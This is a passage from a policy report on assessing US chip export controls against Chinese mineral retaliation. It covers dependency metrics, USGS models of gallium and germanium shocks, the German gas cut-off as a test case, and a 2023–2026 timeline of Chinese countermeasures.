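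A later revision, *An enhanced methodology to monitor the EU's strategic dependencies and vulnerabilities* (Arjona, Connell García and Herghelegiu, 2023), found 204 dependent products in sensitive industries, using data that correct for re-exports, which are goods that enter one country only to leave for another. Their column in World Commerce Review reports that these products make up 9.2% of EU import value and that China is the largest source for 64 of them. The rise from 137 to 204 does not show that dependence grew by half, because the method changed as well as the trade. Arjona and colleagues also identify products with a "single point of failure", where much of world trade relies on very few exporters.

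The list is not very stable. CEPII (2023), a French research centre, found that one in five products that met the criteria in 2018 no longer did so in 2019, and that nearly half of those from 2014 had dropped out within five years. A real strategic weakness should not usually disappear that quickly. Many flagged products are also replaceable. Mejean and Rousseaux argue that a screen based on trade alone must also account for existing production capacity. When the EIB, the EU's investment bank, did this, it found that 40% to 54% of the flagged products had European producers who sold mainly to their home market, and those sales do not appear in export figures. When the bank also considered other suppliers, it found that buyers could easily replace 77% to 80% of the flagged products. A flag is best treated as a reason to investigate a product, and the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that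 the product's supply is safe.

### Chinese content inside goods from third countries

Suppose an American carmaker buys $100 of parts, of which $2 come from China and $20 from a Mexican firm. Its direct dependence on China is 2%. If the Mexican firm spends 15% of its revenue on Chinese components, the Mexican parts contain another $3 of Chinese goods, which brings the carmaker's total dependence to at least 5%. The Mexican firm's Korean supplier may also buy from China, as may suppliers further up the chain. Large companies have too many suppliers to trace this by hand. General Motors has 856 direct suppliers and an estimated 18,000 indirect ones.

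Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, do it with input-output tables, which record what each industry in each country buys from every other. Let *A* be the table of purchases per dollar of output. The direct purchases are *A*, the suppliers' purchases are *A*², those of the suppliers' suppliers are *A*³, and the whole chain adds up to:

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

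Here *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The sum is finite because industries spend less than a dollar on inputs for each dollar of output. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method, and *(I − A)⁻¹* is called the Leontief inverse.

Baldwin and colleagues call the direct figure "face value" exposure and the full one "look-through" exposure. They calculate China's share of all the manufactured inputs that American industries use, including inputs made at home. Their results for 2018 include:

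| US industry | Chinese share, face value | Chinese share, look-through |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing and textiles | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Electrical equipment | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Vehicles | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| Electronics | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Average of 17 industries | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Vehicles therefore depend on China about four times as much as direct purchases suggest. On the full measure, China was the top foreign supplier to every industry except pharmaceuticals, while Chinese manufacturers got only 0.6% of their inputs from the United States. Even so, 3.5% is a small share, and American industry gets more than 80% of its manufactured inputs at home. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that governments should worry about particular products rather than manufacturing as a whole.

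The method cannot identify those products, because the tables only give data by industry. It also doesn't measure how easily buyers can switch suppliers. Textiles have the highest Chinese share in the table, but dozens of countries export cloth. The method is a poor guide to AI hardware in particular, because American electronics firms make a narrow range of goods, and an assessor can learn little from their inputs about the electronics that Americans buy. And a server from Taiwan counts as an investment by the data centre that installs it, so the Chinese gallium inside it never appears among the inputs of American manufacturing.

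More recent data suggest that the hidden part has grown. China's direct share of American goods imports fell from 22% at the end of 2017 to 8% in September 2025, while its share of the manufacturing value in goods that reach the United States through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico rose from 14% in 2017 to 22% in 2023, according to Bloomberg Economics figures in the Taipei Times (2025). The two series have different denominators, so they don't show how much of the direct decline was only rerouting. The OECD, whose tables Baldwin and colleagues used, now publishes experimental estimates of value added in trade up to 2024, which should allow a more current calculation.

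### Single producers, spare capacity and stocks

A high HHI shows that one supplier is large but not whether the others could replace it. For that, an assessor can remove the largest supplier and compare the remaining capacity with demand:

Residual supply ratio = (world capacity − largest supplier's capacity) ÷ demand

If the ratio is below 1, the remaining suppliers can't cover demand even at full output. Schnebele puts capacity for low-purity gallium at 1.6 million kg a year in China and about 120,000 kg elsewhere. CSIS puts annual world demand at a little under 700,000 kg, so the ratio is about 0.17. If the United States had all the non-Chinese capacity to itself, it could cover its reported demand of 19,000 kg six times over, but in practice it would have to bid against Japan, South Korea and Europe. Most of that capacity is also only nominal, since 100,000 kg of it is in countries that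 no longer produce gallium, some of which stopped more than a decade ago.

The same test applies to individual firms, because a country-level HHI does not distinguish between them. The chemical company Sunresin makes as much as 90% of the resin used in the cheapest method of extracting gallium, and China restricts exports of the extraction technology. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but without the resin they would have to use more expensive methods. An assessor should therefore check whether anything needed to make an input, including chemicals and machinery, comes from a single producer.

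Stocks give a country time to respond if a rival cuts off supply. American users held about 3,400 kg of gallium at the end of 2025, roughly nine weeks of reported consumption. Blackwood and DeFilippo report that the government's stockpile held more than 14,000 kg of germanium metal in 2022 but no gallium. The availability of substitutes depends on the use. Silicon amplifiers compete with gallium arsenide in older mid-range mobile phones, but Schnebele finds that gallium arsenide has no effective substitute in many military applications.

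Recent experience suggests that a 99% share does not reliably predict a shortage. China banned gallium exports to the United States for most of 2025, and CSIS warned during the ban that a supply crunch could soon reach production lines. Yet American gallium imports more than doubled that year to an estimated 25,000 kg, at an average price about 30% higher. Intermediaries in third countries presumably kept selling. Stricter Chinese enforcement could reduce those sales, so a future ban could restrict supply more than the 2025 ban did.

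### Poor codes and small values

All of these measures depend on customs codes, which can be too coarse. The American codes for gallium and germanium share their first six digits, 8112.92, and countries classify goods in the same way only down to six digits, so an international screen such as the Commission's can't separate the two metals. Mistakes are also easy to make with finer codes. Blackwood and DeFilippo report that the value of American gallium imports rose by 997.5% from 2021 to 2022, but Schnebele's quantities and prices imply that it only doubled. Blackwood and DeFilippo's chart uses code 8112.92.60, whereas Schnebele lists gallium metal under 8112.92.10, which may explain the difference.

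Trade value is a poor guide to importance, so weighting a dependence index by import value would hide products such as gallium. The United States imported only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, but a 2024 Geological Survey study estimated the loss from a full Chinese embargo at $8 billion.

Dependence can also change faster than the statistics that measure it. EU imports of industrial robots from China rose by 315% between early 2025 and early 2026, according to European Commission data reported by Euronews (2026). The National Board of Trade Sweden finds that the EU's methods have become better at mapping existing dependencies but are less suited to anticipating new ones.

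### Batteries, transformers and magnets in data centres

A chip control may provoke retaliation against the data centres that house American chips. These data centres need transformers and switchgear to bring in power, batteries to keep running through an outage, and fans and pumps with motors that often contain rare-earth magnets. Customs statistics have no code for a data centre, so an assessor has to list its parts and measure dependence on the rival for each one.

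The available figures cover only some of those parts, and none is specific to data centres. The European Commission lists permanent magnets and rechargeable batteries among the products for which both the EU and the United States depend on China. Europe typically buys more than 90% of its imported magnets from China, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies the country. For transformers, the nearest figure is the 5.5% Chinese share of inputs to American electrical equipment, a category that also includes batteries and motors. That share covers only equipment made in the United States, so it excludes transformers imported complete and any Chinese parts in them.

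## Estimating the damage if supply is cut off

China makes 99% of the world's raw gallium. If that supply were cut off, the loss to the United States would depend on how far the price rose, which factories had to cut output and what happened to their customers, so it can't be estimated from China's share alone. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) introduced a model that estimates these effects in order. USGS's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) extended the model to 84 minerals and mineral products.

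### From a cut-off to a new price

Each scenario assumes that one country stops supplying one mineral for a year. In the 2025 version, the lost quantity, *ΔQ*, is what the United States imports from that country, net of exports. It includes a share of what arrives through countries that don't produce the mineral themselves. *Q* is the supply available before the cut-off, which is *ΔQ* plus everything the rest of the world produces. The initial shortfall is:

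n = ΔQ ÷ Q

The price then rises until supply and demand match again. Let *r* be the new price divided by the old one, *εS* the price elasticity of supply and *εD* the price elasticity of demand, which is negative. At the new price, producers offer Q × r^εS minus the lost *ΔQ*, and buyers want Q × r^εD. Setting these equal and dividing by *Q* gives:

n = r^εS − r^εD

A computer finds the *r* that satisfies this equation. The shortage that remains, *n′*, is the fraction by which buyers have cut their use:

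n′ = 1 − r^εD

These equations hold only while other producers have spare capacity. Once they are working at full capacity, a higher price brings out no more of the mineral, and buyers have to absorb the rest of the shortfall. With *K* for the spare capacity, the equations become:

n′ = n − K ÷ Q

r = (1 − n′)^(1/εD)

Suppose a rival provides 40% of the available supply of a metal, and other producers can add 10%. Buyers end up with 30% less. If the demand elasticity is −0.3, the price ratio is 0.7^(1/−0.3), or about 3.3, so the price more than triples. The result is very sensitive to the elasticity:

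| Demand elasticity | Price after a 30% net shortage |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.8 times the old price |
| −0.3 | 3.3 times |
| −0.1 | 35 times |

For gallium, USGS considered a halt to China's net exports to all countries. Users outside China had about 169 tonnes in 2022, of which 159 came from China. Stocks could replace 15 tonnes, and producers elsewhere could add 77.5. With the 10 tonnes that didn't come from China, users would have 102.5 tonnes, or 39.5% less than before. With an estimated demand elasticity of −0.53, the price would rise to 0.605^(1/−0.53), or about 2.6, times its previous level.

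Both the elasticity and the spare capacity are uncertain. USGS estimated the elasticity from 50 observations, with a standard error of 0.31. If the true value were one standard error closer to zero, at −0.22, the same shortage would raise the price almost tenfold. For spare capacity, the central estimate assumes that former gallium producers could restart within six months. A more pessimistic case excludes those producers and also assumes larger Chinese exports and smaller stocks. In that case, users lose 76% of their supply and the price rises about 15-fold.

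### From the shortage to GDP

The next step is to work out which American industries would produce less. USGS uses an input-output table of 402 industries and estimates how much of the mineral each one needs per dollar of output, *m*. If *x′* is an industry's output after the cut-off and *M* is the country's normal use of the mineral, total use has to fit what is left:

Σ (m × x′) = (1 − n′) × M

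Many combinations of output would satisfy this condition. The model selects the one that departs least from normal economic activity, on the reasoning that firms, households and governments try to return to their usual pattern of business as far as they can. In symbols, it minimises:

Σ (z′ − z)² + Σ (y′ − y)² + Σ (v′ − v)²

In this model, *z* is what industries sell to each other, and *y* is final demand, their sales to households, governments, investors and foreign buyers. Value added, *v*, is the wages, profits and taxes that add up to gross domestic product (GDP). The primes mark values after the cut-off. Each industry buys inputs in fixed proportions, so the input-output table links sales to output. No industry may exceed its capacity. An earlier model maximised GDP instead. Analysts using it had to set a minimum level of final demand for every industry, and USGS found that the results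 depended strongly on these largely arbitrary minimums.

An industry that uses the mineral loses value added in two ways, by producing less and by paying more for what it still buys:

v′ = v × (x′ ÷ x) − (P′ − P) × m × x′

*P* and *P′* are the mineral's old and new prices. The model's GDP loss is the total fall in value added across all industries.

When an input is cheap but essential, lost output usually does more damage than higher prices. A chipmaker might, for example, create $100 million of value a year using one tonne of gallium at $400 a kilogram. If it lost 39.5% of its gallium and cut output to match, its value added would fall by $39.5 million. Paying 2.6 times as much for the remaining 605 kg would add only about $0.4 million to the loss. In the 2024 study, higher prices account for 6.1% of the total loss from gallium.

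Some of the model's simplifications make its estimate of the loss too high. The proportions in the table are fixed, so manufacturers that buy chips cannot redesign their products to use different ones. USGS gives the example of wireless links and fibre-optic cables, which can sometimes replace each other. Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The model covers the raw metal, compounds and wafers, but not the finished electronics that foreign factories could no longer make and ship to the United States. It also allocates the remaining mineral to limit disruption to the whole economy, whereas in a real shortage the mineral may go to whichever company stockpiled first.

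### What the model says about Chinese minerals

USGS estimated that losing Chinese gallium and germanium together would reduce US GDP by $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. Gallium alone accounts for $3.1 billion, or 0.013% of GDP. The $8 billion loss cited earlier for a gallium embargo comes from the pessimistic case, not the central estimate.

The 2025 study ran more than 1,200 scenarios, one for each combination of a mineral and a country that might withhold it. Six of the largest losses from a Chinese cut-off are:

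| Mineral | Loss of US GDP | Industry with the largest loss | Share of loss from higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samarium | $4.5 billion | Guided missiles and space vehicles | 50% |
| Lutetium | $2.1 billion | Oil refining | 24% |
| Terbium | $1.8 billion | Electric lamps | 22% |
| Dysprosium | $1.6 billion | Audio and video equipment | 22% |
| Gallium | $1.4 billion | Semiconductors | 8% |
| Germanium | $0.8 billion | Semiconductors | 4% |

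Samarium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets, comes first because almost nobody outside China produces it. Its price is the least reliable part of the estimate. Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025) list a demand elasticity of −0.29 for samarium in an appendix. With that elasticity, a 95% shortage would raise the price about 30,000-fold, which no buyer would pay. Their model therefore caps the price at the point where it would wipe out a buying industry's value added. Half of the samarium loss comes from higher prices, so the total depends heavily on the cap.

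The damage term *D* in the net-benefit sum should be the study's estimate of the loss if a restriction occurs. The study's headline results multiply that loss by the probability that the country imposes a restriction, which USGS estimates from past trade policy. The net-benefit sum already multiplies *D* by a change in probability, so using a headline figure would discount the loss twice. For neodymium, the main rare earth in ordinary magnets, the loss is $383 million, but the headline figure is about $153 million because the probability is 40%. For the six minerals above, the two figures are the same because China had already restricted them and USGS set their probability at 100%.

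The estimates also cover only one year. Multiplying them by five would overstate the loss over five years, because buyers find substitutes and new producers open. If the gallium loss of $1.4 billion halved each year, for instance, the five-year total would be about $2.7 billion before discounting.

### Why the two gallium estimates differ

The estimate for gallium fell by more than half in a year, from $3.1 billion to $1.4 billion. Neither study explains the change, but nearly all of it came from industries other than semiconductors, whose estimated loss fell from about $1.7 billion to $0.07 billion. The semiconductor industry's estimated loss barely changed, from about $1.4 billion in 2024 (46.5% of the total) to $1.35 billion in 2025.

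The elasticities cannot explain this, since demand elasticity only moved from −0.53 to −0.50 and supply elasticity stayed at 0.40. The treatment of semiconductors is a more likely cause. Only about 7% of the industry's output contains gallium, according to the 2024 study. The 2024 model adjusted how much gallium the industry needed as its output fell, but still treated it as one industry with one mix of customers, so makers of circuit boards, car electronics and computers were among the customers that lost output. In 2025 USGS split each industry that uses a mineral into a part that needs it and a part that doesn't. But the study also switched from 2021 to 2023 economic data, and from all of China's net exports to only those that reach the United States. The published results don't separate the effects of these changes.

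The germanium estimate moved in the opposite direction, from $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion. Stocks may partly explain this. The 2024 study subtracted them directly, and they were large enough to offset a cut of up to 58% in China's germanium exports. In the 2025 study, the demand elasticity was meant to account for the release of stocks. Changes in method can halve one estimate and double another, so an assessor should treat a difference of a few hundred million dollars between two minerals as noise.

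American gallium import prices rose 30% during China's 2025 ban, compared with 160% in the model's 2024 scenario. The comparison is only a partial check on the model, because the scenario was harsher, since it cut off every country. The 2025 model considers a cut-off aimed at the United States, but assumes that China can stop other countries from passing its minerals on to American buyers. USGS acknowledges that traders were reportedly already getting around such a restriction on antimony. The modelled losses are therefore closer to an upper bound than to a central forecast for a ban on one country that intermediaries can evade.

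### Why the losses cannot be added together

China rarely restricts one mineral at a time. USGS warns that the sum of the table's rows does not represent the effect of simultaneous cut-offs, because the minerals and the industries that use them interact.

Adding up separate estimates for each material can overstate the damage. In the 2024 study, losing gallium costs $3.1 billion and losing germanium costs $0.4 billion, but losing both costs $3.4 billion. If a radar needs both metals, losing one stops production, so losing the other adds no further cost. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if more of the affected products needed both metals.

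The total can also be far too low when one source or material is the fallback for another. USGS estimates the loss from a Russian palladium cut-off at about $1 billion, and the loss from a South African one at about the same. Each figure is that low because the other country would keep selling. If both stopped together, buyers would have almost no other suppliers, and the loss would be well above $2 billion. Chinese restrictions on several magnet materials could have a similar effect if manufacturers planned to replace one with another. An assessor who expects a package of restrictions needs to model it as a single scenario.

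### What economists expected from the loss of Russian gas

Cut-offs large enough to show up in national accounts are rare. Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a useful test, because economists had published forecasts before it happened.

Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, published theirs on 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had supplied 55% of Germany's gas in 2020. They assumed that other suppliers could replace only a small part of it, leaving a gap of 50%. Power stations could free up almost another 20% by switching to coal or nuclear power. Households, services and industry would then have to manage with 30% less gas, equivalent to about 8% of Germany's energy use. The forecasts depended on how easily they could do so:

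| Model | Loss of German GDP | Cost per person over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model of many industries and countries | 0.2–0.3% | €80–120 |
| Simple model, less oil, gas and coal | 1.3% | €500–700 |
| Simple model, 30% less gas | 2.2% | €800–1,000 |

Their overall estimates ranged from 0.5% to 3%. Industry expected much worse. Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, warned that an abrupt stop could destroy the German economy. In June the consultancy Prognos, working for a Bavarian business association, forecast that a halt to Russian gas would cut output by almost 13% in the second half of 2022.

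### How much a little substitution matters

Much of the gap between these forecasts comes from what they assume about substitution. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which describes how readily producers replace one input with others when its relative price rises. If *σ* is zero, every product follows a fixed recipe, and an economy that needs gas for everything loses 30% of its output when it loses 30% of its gas. A standard production function shows what happens when *σ* is above zero:

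Output = [a × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*E* is the quantity of the scarce input as a fraction of normal, and *a* is its normal share of costs. The other inputs stay at their normal level, and output is 1 before the cut-off. For an input that makes up 1% of costs, a 30% cut gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output | Input's share of costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% |
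| 0.05 | 11% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Raising the elasticity of substitution from zero to 0.1 reduces the estimated loss by more than nine-tenths. Bachmann and colleagues used 0.1 in their simple model. They considered this cautious because studies had found short-run values of 0.2 to 0.4 for households and up to 0.5 for heat in British manufacturing. They argue that forecasts that assume an elasticity of zero are unsuitable for policy.

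The last column can be used to check whether an assumed elasticity is believable. As an input gets scarcer, its price rises, and buyers who can hardly replace it spend a growing share of their income on it. In this example, a forecast of an 11% loss implies that the input's share of costs will rise from 1% to 90%.

The detailed model in the German study follows work by the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, and adds two ways to adapt. Workers and capital can move to the industries where the shortage is worst, and companies can import a gas-intensive product instead of making it. If a German fertiliser plant has to close for lack of gas, for example, its customers can still buy fertiliser from abroad. These adaptations are why the detailed model gives a smaller loss than the simple one, even though both assume low elasticities.

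USGS's mineral model accounts for substitution mainly through the mineral's demand elasticity, which measures how much buyers cut their purchases when the price rises. It assumes that industries further down the supply chain keep using their inputs in fixed proportions. The German example suggests that this assumption overstates losses once buyers have had time to look for other products or suppliers, though it may be close to accurate in the first weeks.

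### What happened in Germany

Russia reduced gas deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Germany did not have to ration gas. Consumption the following winter was roughly a fifth below usual. The economy grew in 2022 as a whole and shrank by less than 1% in 2023, compared with the double-digit loss that Prognos had forecast.

This supports Bachmann and colleagues' view that substitution would limit the damage, but does not show which of their models was right. They had considered an immediate stop in the spring, whereas the actual one came after Germany had spent months filling its storage and was followed by a mild winter. Their forecast also assumed that government spending and monetary policy would prevent a wider slump, and the German government did spend heavily to support households and companies. The loss from the cut-off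 was probably larger than the recorded fall in GDP, because Germany was still recovering from the pandemic and would probably have grown faster with Russian gas.

The damage was also uneven, which the national figure does not show. Chemical companies and other heavy gas users cut production sharply, and some of that production has not returned. The pessimistic forecasts were close to right for ammonia producers.

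### Why small losses gave China so much leverage

Samarium has the largest modelled loss of any Chinese mineral, at about 0.016% of US GDP. USGS advises against adding up its loss estimates, but the total for all 17 minerals it counted as already restricted by China is only about $14.5 billion, or 0.05% of GDP. Losses this small would matter little to a government concerned only with GDP. Yet in 2025 the United States twice eased technology controls as part of deals over Chinese minerals, lifting new licence requirements on chip design software in July and suspending the Affiliates Rule in November.

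Part of the explanation is that a shortage stops individual factories, while the model spreads it over a year and a whole industry. A car plant that receives only 90% of its magnets cannot make up the shortfall by leaving some out of each car. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it ran out of rare-earth magnets. Such a stoppage barely affects annual GDP, especially if the plant later makes up the lost production with overtime, but it happens within weeks and its cause is obvious.

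The losses also fall on very few companies. In the 2025 results, semiconductor makers bear 95% of the gallium loss. The 2024 study valued the American industry's shipments at $58.7 billion, of which products containing gallium made up about 7%, or $4.1 billion. A loss of $1.4 billion is negligible for the country but equals about a third of those sales. Companies facing losses of that size have a strong reason to press for a deal, while the benefits of a chip control are spread across the whole population and are hard to see.

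GDP losses also don't capture the military harm of a shortage. Missiles and navigation instruments account for $3.7 billion of the $4.5 billion samarium loss, but GDP counts an unbuilt missile only as the income its makers would have earned, however badly the armed forces need it. USGS says its figures exclude the consequences for national security beyond these economic effects. Those consequences may be why the US government treats a shortage of a few hundred tonnes of metal as urgent. The assessment should list them separately, for example as the number of months by which a weapons programme would be delayed.

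The damage a country expects from a cutoff can matter more than the damage it suffers. In spring 2022 the German government rejected an immediate embargo on Russian gas, citing the damage to jobs and industry. Russia's leverage was greatest while Germany expected a disaster, and much of it disappeared once the gas had stopped and the economy had adapted. China has so far relaxed its mineral restrictions in return for concessions before American buyers had to adapt fully, so it can make the same threat again.

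If the United States gives up a technology control to end a mineral ban, the ban is short and the recorded damage *D* is small. The loss appears instead in *V*, because the abandoned control no longer delays China. An assessor who looks only at lost GDP would wrongly conclude that the retaliation had failed.

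## Judging how likely retaliation is and what form it would take

The damage from a cut-off counts against a chip control only to the extent that the control makes a cut-off more likely. The best evidence on how much it does so comes from China's actions since 2023, but there are only a handful of episodes, and several have more than one plausible cause.

### Countermeasures and suspensions since 2023

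The table pairs China's main measures with the foreign action that came just before each one. The pairing shows timing, not cause.

| Chinese measure | Preceding action | Lag | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | Dutch controls on chipmaking tools | 3 days | In force |
| Tighter licensing of graphite, 20 October 2023 | US chip rules of October 2023 | 3 days | In force |
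| Ban on dual-use goods for the US military, 3 December 2024 | US controls on memory and chipmaking tools | 1 day | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, 3 December 2024 | The same US controls | 1 day | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for tungsten and four other metals, 4 February 2025 | US tariff of 10% on China | Same day | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | US tariffs on most of the world | 2 days | In force |
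| Rules on more rare earths, batteries and superhard materials, 9 October 2025 | US Affiliates Rule | 10 days | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for some advanced robots, 30 November 2026 | US rule on overseas data centres | 14 days | Starts 29 December 2026 |

The delay before retaliation depends on which foreign controls it is measured from. China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium exports three days after the Dutch rules, but almost nine months after the US rules of October 2022. Trivium China's *Gaming out China's next export controls on critical minerals* calls these requirements China's first tit-for-tat mineral restrictions and attributes them to US-led technology controls.

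The October 2025 rules went furthest. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2025), they were China's first attempt to apply its export control law to goods made abroad. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods between two other countries if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The usual American threshold for US content is 25%. China suspended this provision before it was due to start on 1 December 2025.

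The suspension was part of the truce that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China did the same with its October rules. China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, but kept its ban on supplying the US military and its April 2025 licence requirements for rare earths. Washington said in 2025 that China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls, but the White House summary of a summit in May 2026 dropped that claim, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026).

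Both governments extended the truce in November 2026. BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026), and on 9 November China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rules. A week later, the US government announced its rule on overseas data centres. In response, China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Yet on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium ban by two months (VOA, 2026).

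On 16 October 2026, China published a draft that would restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. These include core technology and weights for models that were trained on "important data" and that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies even before the final list appears, a requirement that ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes as unprecedented. The draft can't be a response to the data centre rule, which came a month later.

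The robot licences are the most recent measure. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that on 4 December a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain". The November rule, however, had still not led to a new mineral ban.

### Chip controls or tariffs?

The December 2024 ban is the clearest response to a chip control. It came one day after the US rule, applied only to the United States, and predated the second Trump administration's tariffs.

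The April 2025 licences are harder to attribute. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence calls them a response to US tariffs, while Triolo attributes them to technology controls. The United States had also added more than 50 Chinese firms to the Entity List ten days earlier. Because the licences apply to every country, their design doesn't show which American action China was responding to.

*PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (Mondaq, 2025) reports that a ministry spokesman cited both the Affiliates Rule and the risk that buyers would divert materials as reasons for the October 2025 rules. Officials had probably prepared much of the package before the Affiliates Rule, since the ten days between the two left very little time to draft six announcements and a worldwide licensing system. The Affiliates Rule may therefore have affected the timing of the October rules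 more than their content. If a restriction does $2 billion of damage a year and a chip control brings it forward by six months, the assessor should count about $1 billion as a cost of the control, rather than the damage from every later year.

The robot licences have at least three possible explanations. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes them as tit-for-tat for American restrictions on foreign robots in July. The licences also came two weeks after the data centre rule. In the same Straits Times article, Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, sees them as part of a systematic effort to control technologies in which Chinese firms play a key role. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives China's own explanation, that the robots have military uses such as reconnaissance.

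A government's official reasons for a trade measure rarely settle whether it is retaliation, or for what. World trade rules generally forbid export bans but make an exception for security, so a government has good reason to cite security whatever its motive. Its complaints are no more precise about which policy it is responding to. According to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*, China's Commerce Ministry objected to US telecommunications rules, chip controls, investment restrictions and sanctions in one statement on 1 December, so an assessor could plausibly link a new Chinese measure to any of them.

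### Counting past episodes

Luck and Gray, in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, examine four episodes between August 2020 and February 2025. They conclude that China has built its export controls largely in direct response to US measures, and that it often responded within days. They also find that China became more willing to escalate after President Trump's re-election. But estimating how often China retaliates also requires counting the US actions it did not retaliate against.

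By a rough count, China introduced or tightened mineral controls within 30 days of three of seven major US actions, or 43%. The seven are the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, the December 2024 controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, the H20 licence requirement, the Affiliates Rule and the November 2026 rule. The count rises to four if it includes the February 2025 metal licences, which came 22 days after the AI Diffusion Rule but on the same day as a tariff. With only seven cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 43% figure runs from 10% to 82%. The 30 days for the November 2026 rule do not end until 16 December.

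The net-benefit calculation uses the change in the probability of retaliation, so the assessor must also estimate how often China acts without a major US action. In the other 43 months or so since October 2022, China introduced at least three sets of mineral controls: on gallium and germanium, on antimony in August 2024, and on the seven rare earths. That is about 7% a month, which would put the effect of a major US action at roughly 36 percentage points. This estimate is crude, and it would be too high if China might have acted anyway in the tense periods when US controls tend to come. But the gallium licences may have been a response to allied chip controls, and excluding them from the background rate would raise the estimate.

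### What the classifiers predict

USGS estimated most of its scenario probabilities with the method in *Estimating the probability of export restrictions to inform mineral criticality* (Ryter and Nassar, 2026). Ryter and Nassar trained several machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from past examples to sort new cases. The classifiers estimate how likely a country is to restrict exports of a given mineral, using factors such as its earlier bans, quotas and licences and its dominance of world exports. Their rankings differ considerably, but combined they put Indonesia, China, Tanzania and the United States among the highest risks.

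The average probability across all scenarios is about 4%. USGS assigned 100% to the 17 minerals China had already restricted. That is too high, because USGS modelled a complete halt for a year. China only required export licences for many of these minerals, and gallium kept reaching the United States even under the 2025 ban.

In a dispute, the error can go the other way, because a model trained mostly on ordinary export restrictions will give little weight to the event that matters here, a new control by a rival government. Most export restrictions have little to do with retaliation. Governments also use them to hold down domestic prices, raise revenue or attract processing plants. The OECD links the faster growth of restrictions on raw materials in 2022–23 partly to the jump in prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and reports that growth slowed in 2024 as markets calmed. But China banned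 gallium exports to the United States in December of that year.

Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose 2% of the cases in the data involve a serious dispute, and countries restrict exports in 60% of those cases but in only 3% of the rest. The average is:

0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 3% ≈ 4%

A model with no information about disputes would predict about a 4% chance in every case, even in a dispute, where the true chance is 60%. The USGS estimates for palladium suggest a similar problem. The estimated chance of a restriction is 4.1% for Russia and 3.9% for South Africa, although Russia has far worse relations with the United States. USGS explains that Russia rarely restricts mineral exports, perhaps because it needs the revenue.

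Estimating a separate probability for each mineral also hides the risk that several will be banned together. If three minerals each had an independent 4% chance of a ban, the chance that all three would be banned would be 0.04³, or about one in 16,000. But China banned gallium, germanium and antimony in a single order, so an assessor should estimate one probability for the whole package.

### Evidence from earnings calls

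Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *Geoeconomic Pressure*, measure economic pressure using what companies tell investors. They ran large language models over 1.2 million earnings call transcripts and analysts' reports. According to their non-technical summary of an earlier version, a short prompt first finds the documents in which a firm discusses such pressure, and a longer one then extracts details such as who imposed the measure, on whom, and how the firm responded. They count a response only if the firm itself attributes it to the policy, for example by saying it is expanding a factory "because of" tariffs. Mentioning tariffs and an expansion separately is not enough.

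In the export control data, the United States imposes the pressure in 63% of cases and China in 12%. Semiconductors are the means of pressure in 45% of cases, and metals and minerals in 15%. To check their method, Clayton and colleagues looked at 100 Chinese firms on US control lists. The method flagged 25% of them at least once as affected by export controls, compared with 6.7% of other Chinese firms. It therefore detects real pressure, but it missed three-quarters of the firms that were certainly under it, perhaps because they had no reason to discuss it with investors.

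The method's main advantage is that firms talk about measures they expect. Threats that work barely show up in trade statistics, because the target gives way before anyone cuts off supply. A rise in the number of American firms worried about Chinese mineral controls could therefore warn of retaliation before any shipment stops. It would not give the probability that a particular US rule provokes a ban, since that depends on Chinese officials, and earnings calls only record what firms say.

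Clayton and colleagues also provide a formula that can help to predict *which* goods a government will withhold. The target's percentage loss from losing an input is roughly proportional to:

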